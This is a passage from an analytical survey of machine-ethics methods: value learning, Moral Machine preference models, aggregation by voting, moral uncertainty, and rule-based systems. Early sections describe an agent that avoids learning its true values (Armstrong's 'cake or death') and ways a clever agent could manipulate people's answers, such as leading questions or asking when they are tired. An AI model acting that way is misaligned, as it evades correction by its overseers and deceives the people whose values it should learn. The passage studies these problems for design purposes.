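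The published totals don't quite support this if the robot starts with even odds. The long route scores 5.7 whatever the owner prefers, while asking averages 5.6. But the long route's total seems to omit the penalty of −10 for a burnt object. With the penalty, the long route falls to 5.2 and asking to 5.35, so asking scores higher. The margin is small either way because the long route is nearly as good as the short one even for an owner who cares only about the object.

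### Why an agent might avoid the answer

Armstrong devised the "cake or death" problem to show that an agent able to learn new values may have a reason not to. Suppose the agent scores its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking one cake, which scores 0.5, or killing three people, which scores 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people and score 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

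The obvious fix is to score later actions by the values the agent will hold then, but this doesn't solve another version of the problem. Suppose the agent has deduced that the companion will answer "cake", but its values stay evenly divided until it hears the answer. Asking leads to one cake and a score of 1, while not asking still leads to three deaths and a higher score of 1.5.

An agent that knows what it will be told should already believe it. Armstrong turns this into a rule called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the probability the agent expects to assign later to any set of values. The same rule applies to beliefs about facts in Bayesian reasoning. An answer can still move the probability of "cake is right" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided the agent considers both answers equally likely beforehand.

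This rule still leaves a gap. Suppose the agent can do one of the two things three times and the other only once, but doesn't yet know which is the easy one. It can expect to score 1.5 by doing whichever turns out to be easy. Now a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the hard one. It could then score only 1, so it has a reason to avoid the source, even though "cake" and "death" remain equally probable. Armstrong therefore extends the rule to probabilities that depend on any other fact, but says it isn't clear how to build an agent that obeys it.

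Armstrong's fallback is an indifferent agent. When somebody changes its values, a correction to its score cancels whatever it would have gained or lost, so it has no reason to resist the change or to ask about its values.

Abel and colleagues avoid the difficulty by treating the right values as a hidden fact about the world. The agent's objective stays the same, and only its estimate of that objective changes. The companion's answer depends on the hidden fact, so an agent that expects to hear "cake" must already think baking is right, and it gains nothing by staying ignorant. It also has no reason to perform horrible experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong, because the same calculation includes the harm the experiments might do.

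This solution depends on how accurately the designer models people's answers. Armstrong lists ways a clever agent could influence those answers, such as asking leading questions or choosing a moment when people are tired. If the model treats every answer as true, a tired patient who agrees to anything will make the agent certain of something false. The agent can also learn only those values that the designer included as possibilities. In cake or death, for example, it could never learn that the companion wants to be left alone. Exact solutions to partially observable problems also soon become impractical to compute, so Abel and colleagues call for approximate methods with a guaranteed limit on their error.

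### Learning a person's weights from eight answers

Few people would put up with a machine that asked them about everything. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) use other people's answers to reduce the number of questions. Their data come from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In each of a session's 13 dilemmas, the visitor decides whether the car should stay on course or swerve, which determines who dies. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people.

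The model first describes each choice as a list of who would survive, for example two old men and a girl. The site has twenty characters, including a female doctor and a dog, and the list also records whether pedestrians are crossing on a red light. The model then translates the list into 18 more abstract features such as "old", "female" or "doctor". Each respondent has a weight for every feature, and the value of a choice is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. If U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, then:

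P(swerve) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U))

Suppose someone gives a weight of 1.5 to "young", 0.4 to "old" and 0 to every other feature. Swerving would save one child and staying would save two old people, so U = 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. The model predicts that this person will swerve with a probability of about 0.67.

Thirteen answers are too few to determine 18 weights. Kim and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that each person's weights come from a distribution shared by their group, such as a country. The model estimates each person's weights together with the group's average weights and how much the weights vary between members.

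A simplified calculation shows how this helps. Suppose the group's average weight for "young" is 1, with a variance of 0.25. One member's few answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of 3, but so uncertainly that this estimate has a variance of 1. Bayesian updating weights each number by 1 divided by its variance:

(4 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ (4 + 1) = 1.4

The model's estimate for this person is slightly above the group's average. If further answers also pointed to 3 and reduced the variance to 0.1, the estimate would rise to about 2.4. A new member's estimate starts near the group's average and depends more on their own answers as they answer more questions.

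The model also learns which weights are correlated. If people in a group who care a lot about infants usually care about pregnant women too, a person's answer to a dilemma involving an infant helps predict their answer to one involving a pregnant woman but no infant.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues drew on the first 13 answers of 10,000 visitors. They trained it on eight answers from each person and predicted the other five, using groups of 4 to 128 people. They compared it with three simpler models:

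- one set of weights for everybody, with a separate weight for each character
- one set of weights for everybody, on the abstract features
- separate weights for each person, with no shared group

Kim and colleagues plot the accuracy of the four models as curves and give no percentages in their discussion. The hierarchical model improved steadily as the group grew. The model with separate weights did not improve, because it estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone. They credit the hierarchical model's lead over that model to the shared group, and its lead over the second model to individual weights. The second model's lead over the first reflects the benefit of abstract features.

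In data from 1,727 Americans, people took longer to answer dilemmas where the model's prediction was close to 50%, which suggests that the model captures something about how hard a choice is. Some of the delay could just be reading time, since a crowded scene takes longer to read and may also be more evenly balanced.

### Turning a million models into one decision

Kim and colleagues predict individual answers but don't say what a car should do when people disagree. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) address this question in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using 18 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people. They learn a set of weights for each person, average the sets, and have the car pick the option that scores highest on the average weights.

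They call this voting because of a theorem about their model, in which a person's utility for an option varies randomly around its average in a bell curve. If the averaged weights describe society in this way, the option with the highest average utility wins or ties under any voting rule that treats options alike and never ranks an option lower for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, so it doesn't matter which of them the designer picks.

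But the theorem applies only after the averaging, which can change which option wins. Suppose two people each have a utility difference of 1 in favour of option A, which means that they would choose it 84% of the time. A third has a difference of 3 in favour of B and would almost never choose A. In a vote based on those probabilities, A gets 56% and wins. The averaged model chooses B, because the third person's extreme weights bring the average difference to (1 + 1 − 3) ÷ 3 ≈ −0.33.

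Such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data. When Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a vote among a sample of the individual models, the two picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how little the averaging changes the result, not how accurately the system captures people's judgments. They could be just as high if every individual model were badly wrong.

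The individual models may well have been inaccurate, because each person had answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation with known preferences, the voting method found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per person and 92.4% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and suggest the hierarchical model as a remedy. Kim and colleagues regard the voting method as a natural complement to their own, so a designer could use the hierarchical model to estimate each person's weights and then aggregate them.

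### Learning norms by watching

People's actions also reveal what they think is right. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes simulated agents that infer social norms from behavior. The agents gather apples beside a river, and the apples grow back more slowly if nobody cleans the water. Each agent starts with a list of 68 possible norms, such as a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted, and assumes that the others pursue their own interests within a shared set of norms. When an agent sees another walk past apples on someone else's land, it assigns a higher probability to a norm against taking them, because self-interest alone would not explain leaving them.

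A newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five of the norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. With five real norms, that means it accepted roughly 13 and was wrong about nine.

Some of the mistakes were near-duplicates of real norms, and others came from coincidence. Because the cleaners kept the river clean, the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was badly polluted, and concluded that moving was forbidden then. It also gave one real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, a probability of only about 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, which looked much the same as having no duty.

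### What forced choices leave out

Moral Machine visitors have to pick one of two outcomes, even if they can't decide. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that such answers can mislead a system that learns from them.

Some values concern a whole pattern of decisions. Suppose a care robot can make one visit in the morning and one in the evening, each to either Ann or Ben. A woman strongly believes that each should get one visit, but she also slightly favours Ann, her sister. When she is asked only about the morning, she doesn't know who will get the evening visit, so equality gives her no reason to prefer either and she chooses Ann. Asked separately about the evening, she chooses Ann again for the same reason. The learner concludes that Ann should get both visits, although the woman would much rather each got one. Flanigan and Si prove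 that no number of questions about single visits can reveal how much weight she gives to equality.

The other problem is indecision. Flanigan and Si reviewed interviews with 20 people who had compared candidates for a kidney transplant. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying they were uncomfortable choosing. A person may be torn between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers, or may not care whether a trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Kim and colleagues' model would represent both as a probability near 50%.

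Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved their indecision by tossing a coin, by following their most important value, or by favouring whoever resembled them. A learner that took these answers at face value still made good decisions on average, losing 0.5% to 2.6% of the typical difference between the best and worst choices. In the worst cases it lost 17% to 39% of the largest possible difference.

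When the simulated people could say they were undecided, the learner needed far fewer questions. At a moderate level of indecision, the total error in its estimated weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. Even after 100 questions, the error was 0.16 with forced choices and 0.34 when the learner discarded the undecided answers. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that two considerations are close in weight. However, real people might overuse the option to save effort, which the simulation does not include.

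Disagreement between people can be informative too. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) presents a Bayesian model of more than 250,000 human labels of the moral values expressed in texts. The model does not assume that each text has one correct label, and it separates disagreement among people from uncertainty about the language models being tested.

### Predicting a judgment and justifying it

All of these systems estimate what people think is right, and people can be wrong. In cake or death, the best policy is to ask and then kill three people if the companion says so. Armstrong acknowledges this by defining a "moral fact" as whatever the programmers made relevant to the agent's morality. The simulated agents that started without norms converged on shared ones, many of which served no purpose. An agent could predict perfectly which of these pointless norms the others would obey and still have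 no good reason to obey them itself.

The problem is more acute with Moral Machine data, because the characters differ in gender, fitness and social status. If visitors tend to save athletes over large people, an accurate model will too. It can explain the decision by citing the weight for fitness, but the large person's family would learn only that other people share the preference. Moor ranked the fully ethical agent, which can justify its judgments as well as make them, above the explicit ethical agent. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, only humans currently count as fully ethical agents.

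Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have debated the true principles for centuries without agreeing, and a car whose brakes have failed must act before they do. Where no ground truth is available, they would use an approximation that society agrees on. They also limit the method to emergencies in which every technical solution has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do. This is a reasonable defence of having some procedure, and an average of many people's views is probably better than one engineer's. But it doesn't show that the average is close to the truth, or that the car should use all the preferences it can measure.

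They also argue, following Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, that individual moral mistakes cancel out when many people's views are combined. This works for mistakes that point in different directions, such as those of visitors who clicked carelessly, but not for a prejudice that most people share, which a larger sample only reproduces more reliably.

Noothigattu and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to add ethical or legal principles over time and use the societal choice only where the principles give no answer. A designer could start by deleting the features for gender and profession, which the researchers themselves describe as contentious. A principle of equal treatment would have to justify the deletion, since the data contain no reason to ignore what people said.

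The objection is much weaker when the people answering are those the decision concerns. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, in which donors, recipients, volunteers and staff helped decide how to distribute donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These people know the work and have to live with the results, so their agreement gives the system some legitimacy that anonymous visitors' clicks cannot. For the care robot, the patient's own answer about how much she minds an intrusion nearly settles that question, but her opinion on which of two other patients deserves help first has no such authority, even if a model could predict it equally well.

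## Uncertain theories: agents that divide their confidence between moral theories

Two nurses may agree on every fact about two patients, including what each patient wants, and still disagree about whom to help first. One would help the patient who would benefit more, while the other gives extra weight to helping the patient who is worse off. A care robot's designer who can't tell which nurse is right won't find out by asking the patients more questions.

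In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord ask how people should act when they are unsure which moral theory is right. In their framework, a person divides their credence among several moral theories. Each theory gives every available action a choiceworthiness, which measures how strong the reasons for the action are.

MacAskill and colleagues reject the policy of following whichever theory seems most plausible, partly because its results depend on how finely people divide up theories. Suppose someone has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different theories that favour the worse off. Under this policy, they would have to follow utilitarianism even when the action is wrong according to all 98 other theories.

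The policy also ignores how much is at stake. In another of their examples, Susan has three options and is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Option A is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Option C is the reverse. Option B is slightly wrong either way. Following either theory means a 50% risk of doing something extremely wrong, so B seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain it is slightly wrong.

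They conclude that people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Sophie, for example, won't eat any animal that is a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She may not know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

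### Maximum expected choiceworthiness

For uncertain facts, the standard method is expected utility. Its moral counterpart is to choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

expected choiceworthiness of an action = C₁ × W₁ + C₂ × W₂ + …

Here C₁ is the credence in theory 1, and W₁ is the choiceworthiness that theory 1 gives the action. Suppose a care robot discovers that a patient is drinking heavily in secret and has to decide whether to tell the doctor. Theory 1 looks at the patient's health, while theory 2 condemns breaches of confidence:

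| | Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Theory 2 (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the doctor | +10 | −20 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot should keep the secret, although theory 1 is more plausible, because theory 2 treats the matter as more serious.

Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that designers should make machines uncertain about morality. Bhargava and Kim wrote about moral uncertainty in autonomous vehicles the same year. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, call Bogosian's work the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI, and point out that it gives no concrete algorithms or experiments. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, cite all three works as ways to combine the values of different groups in society. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, have since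 implemented the formula by combining the outputs of models based on three ethical theories.

### The problem of scale

If we halve every number under theory 2, telling the doctor scores −10 on that theory and the total becomes 6 − 4 = +2, so the robot should tell. Theory 2 still ranks the options in the same order, and if it covered more options, the relative sizes of the gaps between them would also stay the same. Only the unit has changed, as when converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The verdict changes once theory 2's numbers fall below three-quarters of their original size, and nothing in the theory determines which size is correct.

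The natural remedy is to find something that both theories value and set it equal on both scales. MacAskill and colleagues show how this can fail with two closely related theories. Utilitarianism counts every extra year of good life equally. Prioritarianism gives more weight to people who have had less, which they represent by taking the square root of each person's total years. Annie and Betty have each lived 16 years, and a drug would give each of them nine more. Both theories imply that saving both is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one looks like a suitable common unit:

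Utilitarianism: 25 − 16 = 9

Prioritarianism: √25 − √16 = 1

One prioritarian point is therefore worth nine utilitarian points. But if Annie and Betty have each lived 64 years, saving one of them scores √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 for the prioritarian and still 9 for the utilitarian. One prioritarian point is then worth between 16 and 17 utilitarian points, so the exchange rate depends on whose life is used to set it.

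Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated the problem with a simulated trolley heading for X people, which the agent can switch to a side track, where it will hit one. Their utilitarian theory counts everyone who is hit. Their deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. With equal credence in both, under the formula, the agent switches when X is greater than 2. If the designer sets the deontological penalty at −10 instead, X has to be greater than 11. The trolleys in their experiments never threatened more than ten people, so an arbitrary choice of unit would determine whether an evenly divided agent ever saved anyone.

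The insulin planner by Kolker and colleagues needs no common scale because it ranks theories instead of giving them credences.

### Fanaticism

The problem of fanaticism is that a theory assigning very large values can decide the result even when the agent has little confidence in it. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. Utilitarianism scores the lie at +9.99. If absolutism scores it at minus infinity, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity, and Doug has to let ten people die.

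With infinite scores, the formula soon becomes unable to rank Doug's options at all. He should also have a tiny credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, and both options then have a chance of being infinitely wrong.

MacAskill and colleagues reply mainly that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, for example when someone gives even a tiny probability to an infinitely good heaven. They think no one has found a fully satisfactory solution. This is a fair defence of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it doesn't help a designer whose robot has to choose. Banning infinite numbers doesn't help much either. If the penalty for lying is −1,000 and the credence in absolutism is 1%, absolutism contributes −10, just enough to outweigh the 9.89 from utilitarianism.

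They also suggest that absolutism might only rank actions, without implying how much worse one is than another. For such theories they recommend the Borda rule, a voting method in which each option gets one point for every option ranked below it. Weighted by credence, lying gets 0.99 points and not lying gets 0.01, so Doug may lie. This removes the fanaticism, but it also ignores differences in seriousness, which were the reason for using the formula instead of following a favourite theory.

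### Equal influence for equal credence

If nobody can establish how two theories' scales compare, a designer can at least try to give equally credible theories equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good, and every theory's worst option as equally bad.

MacAskill and colleagues object that Lockhart's rule favours theories that sort actions into just two groups. Suppose the worst option on a utilitarian theory is forcing ten billion people to live in agony, while an absolutist theory puts every forbidden act at the bottom of its scale. If the rule is applied to all possible choices, one lie scores as badly on the absolutist scale as all that agony does on the utilitarian one. Under the rule, a person with 1% credence in absolutism would then be wrong to lie to a murderer at the door to save their family.

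They prefer variance voting, which equalizes how widely each theory spreads its scores. The designer subtracts the theory's average from each score, then divides by the theory's standard deviation. For the secret drinker, theory 1's scores of 10 and 0 become +1 and −1, and theory 2's scores of −20 and 0 become −1 and +1. Telling the doctor wins with 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Halving theory 2's scale doesn't change this result.

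However, telling the doctor would still win if theory 2 had scored it at −20,000. When a choice has only two options and the designer adjusts the scores for that choice alone, the theory with more credence always wins. To represent a choice as unusually serious, the designer has to compare it with other choices. Ecoffet and Lehman do this by averaging the variance over all the situations the agent encounters.

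A simplified version of their trolley problem shows the effect. The agent makes one choice between two options, and X is spread evenly from 1 to 10. The utilitarian scores have a standard deviation of about 2.6, and the deontological scores have one of 0.5. With equal credence in the two theories, the agent switches the trolley when X is greater than about 6.2. With a credence of 0.75 in utilitarianism, it switches when X is greater than about 2.7. Multiplying the deontological penalty by ten changes neither threshold.

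### Voting with a limited budget

Ecoffet and Lehman's other method is called Nash voting. In place of a single reward, the agent has a separate choiceworthiness score for each theory, and a small learning program represents each theory. An episode works as follows:

1. Every program starts with the same budget of votes.
2. At each step, every program votes for or against each available action, with votes of any size.
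3. The agent multiplies the votes by the credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total.
4. The agent deducts the size of the votes from each program's budget. If a program has overspent, the agent shrinks its votes to fit.

The programs train against one another by trial and error, each to maximize total choiceworthiness according to its own theory. Ideally they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no program could do better by changing only its own voting strategy.

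The credences multiply the votes rather than the budgets so that dividing a theory into versions that agree about a case doesn't change the result. Sensitivity to such divisions also counted against following a favourite theory. Suppose the credences multiplied the budgets instead, and each extra vote had a higher price, so that a budget of 0.4 bought √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes and a budget of 0.6 bought about 0.77. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, would beat deontology, with 0.4. But if a philosopher then divided deontology equally into two versions with the same view of the trolley, each would have a budget of 0.2, and together they would buy about 0.89 votes and win.

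### What the agents did in the trolley experiments

The agents moved around a small grid, and standing on a particular square switched the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman tested many combinations of credence and X in several versions of the problem:

| Situation | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| One trolley | The theory with more credence wins, whatever X is | Switches more readily as X rises |
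| Two trolleys in a row | The first choice partly reflects X | Still responds to X |
| A compromise is available | Almost never chooses it | Chooses it when credences are similar |
| Someone adds a disastrous option | No effect | Often stops switching |

With a single trolley, a program gains nothing by saving votes, so it uses its whole budget even if it only slightly prefers one option. When a second trolley was coming and X was still unknown, the programs learned to save votes if little was at stake in the first choice. The two-trolley case is closer to real life, where an agent seldom knows that a decision is its last.

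In the compromise problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. The scores were:

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is more than 2, switching is only one point short of the best option on either theory. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting did not select switching, because the program with slightly more credence behind it could impose its preferred option. When the programs were trained without information about which theory they would face, the agent sometimes compromised. Variance voting avoided this problem because it computes each theory's votes directly from its scores, which prevents tactical voting.

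The disastrous option exposed a weakness in variance voting. The agent could trigger a "doomsday" that scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Neither theory favoured it and the agent never chose it, but its presence often changed the choice from switching to doing nothing. In the simplified version above, it raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores from 2.6 to about 140, but that of the deontological scores only from 0.5 to about 4.5. The difference between one death and ten then becomes very small on the utilitarian scale. At equal credence, the threshold for switching rises from about six people to 32. This is a serious defect for a robot, because almost any real situation includes some appalling action that nobody would consider.

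Deleting such options before the vote isn't a general solution. If the agent had even a small credence in a third theory that favoured doomsday, the designer would have to put the option back. Ecoffet and Lehman connect the problem to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Unless a single theory dictates every result, no deterministic voting rule can meet both of these conditions:

- If every theory prefers one action to another, the agent doesn't choose the worse one (the Pareto condition).
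- Adding another option doesn't make the agent switch between the options it already had.

They prove that variance voting meets the Pareto condition and suspect, without proof, that Nash voting meets only the other condition. The theorem would not apply to a lottery that picks one theory at random, with probability equal to its credence. But if a theory with a credence of 0.1% favoured shutting down the internet permanently, an agent that drew a new theory at every step would eventually do it.

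The experiments also revealed a problem that doesn't appear in one-off dilemmas. In another version, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. With ordinary Q-learning, a standard way to estimate the long-term value of actions, the agent often lied and then didn't push, so it did something wrong according to deontology and saved nobody. The utilitarian value of lying was calculated as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, but deontology could outvote it. Ecoffet and Lehman corrected this by basing the estimates on what the agent would actually do next, given all its theories. After that, the agent rarely told a pointless lie, and they attribute the remaining cases to imperfect training.

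These results show how the voting rules behave, but they are weaker evidence about how well agents could learn them. Each result comes from one training run in a very small world. Training with Nash voting was often unstable, and when it was, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the outcome they judged most representative.

### The firefighting robot

All these methods use the same credences for every action in a decision. Szabo and Modgil think credences should depend on the context and can differ between two actions in the same situation. Their example is a small firefighting robot called FROBO in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. One room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and another contains an unconscious patient. FROBO can put out the fire in only one of the rooms.

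Assessing the left room on utilitarian grounds requires forecasting the blockade, and FROBO has little time or computing power to do that. Applying a rule about rescuing people in immediate danger requires no forecast. Szabo and Modgil therefore want utilitarianism to count for less when FROBO evaluates the left room. They also discuss lowering credence in utilitarianism when distant consequences are uncertain, and in rule-based theories when a situation is too new for the rules to have anticipated it.

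They give each pair of action and theory a number between 0 and 1 for how well the theory works in that context. FROBO multiplies it by the original credence and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the original credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, and that the numbers for the left room are 0.1 and 1:

Utilitarianism: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which becomes 0.06 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.13

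Deontology: 1 × 0.4 = 0.40, which becomes 0.40 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.87

For the right room, both numbers are 1 and the credences stay the same. The left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the right room scores 0 under utilitarianism and 3 under deontology. The totals are about 0.13 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so FROBO rescues the patient. With the original credences, the totals would have been 0.6 and 1.2, so FROBO would still have rescued the patient.

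The adjustment does change the outcome in their other example, which compares two kinds of utilitarianism. Act utilitarianism calculates the consequences of each action. Two-level utilitarianism follows established rules, such as a rule to save lives, and calculates consequences only where no rule exists. FROBO's computing power is so limited in this example that every calculation gets a 0.1. Only the two-level assessment of the right room gets a 1, because it relies on a rule.

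| | Credence, left room | Score, left room | Credence, right room | Score, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room, but FROBO goes to the right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to favour an action whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations are possible with any adjustment method that can produce every set of credences, if the method of combining scores is responsive enough to those credences. Expected choiceworthiness meets this second condition.

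### Does Simpson's paradox explain the result away?

Szabo and Modgil argue that the violation is a version of Simpson's paradox rather than a defect. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They give the example of the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a larger share of men than of women overall, although women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments. More of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

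Suppose 80 of 100 men apply to an easy department, which admits 60% of them, and 20 apply to a hard one, which admits 10%. Of 100 women, 20 apply to the easy department, which admits 70%, and 80 apply to the hard one, which admits 20%. Women have the higher admission rate in both departments, but 50 men and only 30 women get in overall. FROBO's theories correspond to the departments, its rooms to men and women, and its credences to the shares of applicants. The right room wins because most of its weight falls on the theory with high scores.

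This account of the arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that FROBO should act on the total. At Berkeley, the overall figures suggested a bias against women that the figures for individual departments mostly did not support. If the parallel holds, FROBO should trust the separate theories, which both favour the left room.

The parallel also fails in an important way, because men and women applied to different departments, whereas FROBO's choice of room doesn't affect which moral theory is right. If a credence is the probability that a theory is true, it should be the same for both rooms.

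The calculation doesn't penalize the left room for its unreliable forecast, though Szabo and Modgil could answer that their adjusted credences measure how reliable each assessment is. Both theories get a 0.1 in the left room, so rescaling restores the original credences of 0.6 and 0.4. The reversal comes entirely from the right room, where a score of 0 loses weight and a score of 3 gains it.

The reversal also depends on where a theory's scale has its zero. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level scores, the left room gets 1 and the right room 0. The gap between them is unchanged, so with ordinary credences the same room would win as before. With adjusted credences, the left room totals 1 and the right room 0, so the reversal disappears. The method therefore requires the designer to justify the zero point of each scale as well as its unit. Subtracting each theory's average first, as in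 variance voting, would prevent the reversal when there are only two options.

FROBO's doubt about the blockade concerns a fact, so it could go into the scores instead. Suppose there is an even chance that the blockade ends soon and the insulin turns out to be worth nothing. The left room's scores fall from 1 and 4 to 0.5 and 2. With the original credences, its total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, against 1.2 for the right room. FROBO still rescues the patient, but its choice is no longer one that every theory rejects, because two-level utilitarianism now favours the right room too. This won't work for every contextual factor, but it works for the forecast that motivated the example.

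### Where the credences come from

MacAskill and colleagues treat credences as an individual's own degrees of belief, and leave open whether to use those the person actually has or those the person ought to have. A machine has no credences until someone supplies them. Ecoffet and Lehman let the designer set fixed credences, based on the designer's own beliefs or a survey of people with a stake in the system. They train their networks with many different credences as input, so an operator can change the credences later without retraining the agent.

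In Szabo and Modgil's main account, the original credence in each theory is the share of a population that favours it. Researchers would measure these shares with simulated dilemmas like those on the Moral Machine website. The 0.6 and 0.4 for FROBO are only illustrative. Szabo and Modgil also chose the 0.1 for unreliable calculations, and they don't claim that people adjust credences this way or that machines should.

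They propose that a system could instead learn an individual's credences through conversation. In their example, an assistant planning Sally's holiday tells her that Malaga would cause less pollution than Lanzarote, and reminds her that she usually insists on good value in hotels. Sally replies that she will hardly be in the hotel, so pollution matters more this time. The assistant records how much weight she gave each consideration in that context. This differs from the Bayesian models that infer people's values from their choices, because Sally can give her reasons and change her mind.

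An agent's credence in a moral theory can represent the share of people who favour it or the probability that it is right. If 60% of people favour utilitarianism, fairness to them is a reason to give it 60% of the influence over a public system. Their support is a much weaker reason to think that utilitarianism has a 60% chance of being right. MacAskill and colleagues observe that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so the case for proportional influence is more convincing when the credences represent shares of the population.

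Ecoffet and Lehman hope that agents will one day revise their own credences from experience, but it is unclear what experience would count as evidence for a moral theory. A care robot can find out whether a patient has fallen by opening the bedroom door. The trolley agent can learn how many people each action harms, but it would find no evidence on its grid about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it.

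## Why logic has been used more: the proposed reasons tested

About two-thirds of the published systems use logic, and the surveys that report this also offer tentative reasons for it. Tolmeijer and colleagues write "may" and "perhaps", Zhong and colleagues write "we believe", and neither team tested its suggestions. Other possible reasons come from research with different aims, on verification and the amount of computation required. But the tables in the 2020 survey list each system's moral theory, technique, date and type of evaluation, which is enough to check some of the explanations roughly.

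### Rules and duties

Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that designers may mostly use classical AI techniques because rules correspond directly to deontological ethics. A duty such as "do not enter when the patient has asked for privacy" is already close to a line of code. Legal and professional codes have the same form. Zhong and colleagues list systems that follow the Rules of the Air, the Highway Code or the laws of war.

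Matching the survey's table of theories with its table of techniques supports this idea. Of the 15 systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues class as purely deontological, 11 use logic, compared with only two of the nine purely consequentialist systems. But the other 20 of the 33 logic-based systems mix several theories, let the user choose one, or fit no theory clearly. The choice of technique could also have influenced the choice of theory, since somebody who wants to use logic has a reason to choose a theory made of duties.

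Tolmeijer and colleagues also think it is easier to encode general rules than to build a system that may have to handle unknown cases. They offer this to explain why few systems are particularist, so it applies to case-based reasoning only to the extent that case-based systems are particularist. It doesn't explain why logic is more common than calculation. Zhong and colleagues find that utility-based methods tend to produce a working prototype more easily than other top-down methods, including logic. For example, Jeremy, a utility-based system, only multiplies and adds.

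A rule can also be easy to write but hard to apply. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, points out that a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" works only if the machine recognizes X correctly and Y is the right response every time X occurs. The elder-care robot's three rules were easy to write, but they failed the second condition when the resident never came out of the bathroom.

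### Proving what an agent will choose

Logic also lets designers prove things about a system before anyone uses it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, wanted evidence that would help a regulator decide whether to certify an unmanned aircraft. People assume that a human pilot will break the Rules of the Air if necessary to save a life, but they can't assume this of a machine, so its designers have to program that behaviour and show that the program works.

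Their system, ETHAN, normally follows plans written by a programmer, which it assumes are ethical. If no plan applies, or those it has tried have failed, it calls a separate planner to produce new ones. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, which are ranked by seriousness. ETHAN prefers the plan whose most serious concern ranks lower. If two plans tie, it prefers the one that might violate fewer concerns at that rank and, if they are still tied, at each lower rank in turn.

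In one test scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Another aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and a member of the airport staff has wandered onto the ground to the right. A higher rank means a worse violation:

| Plan | Concerns it might violate |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with a person (3) |
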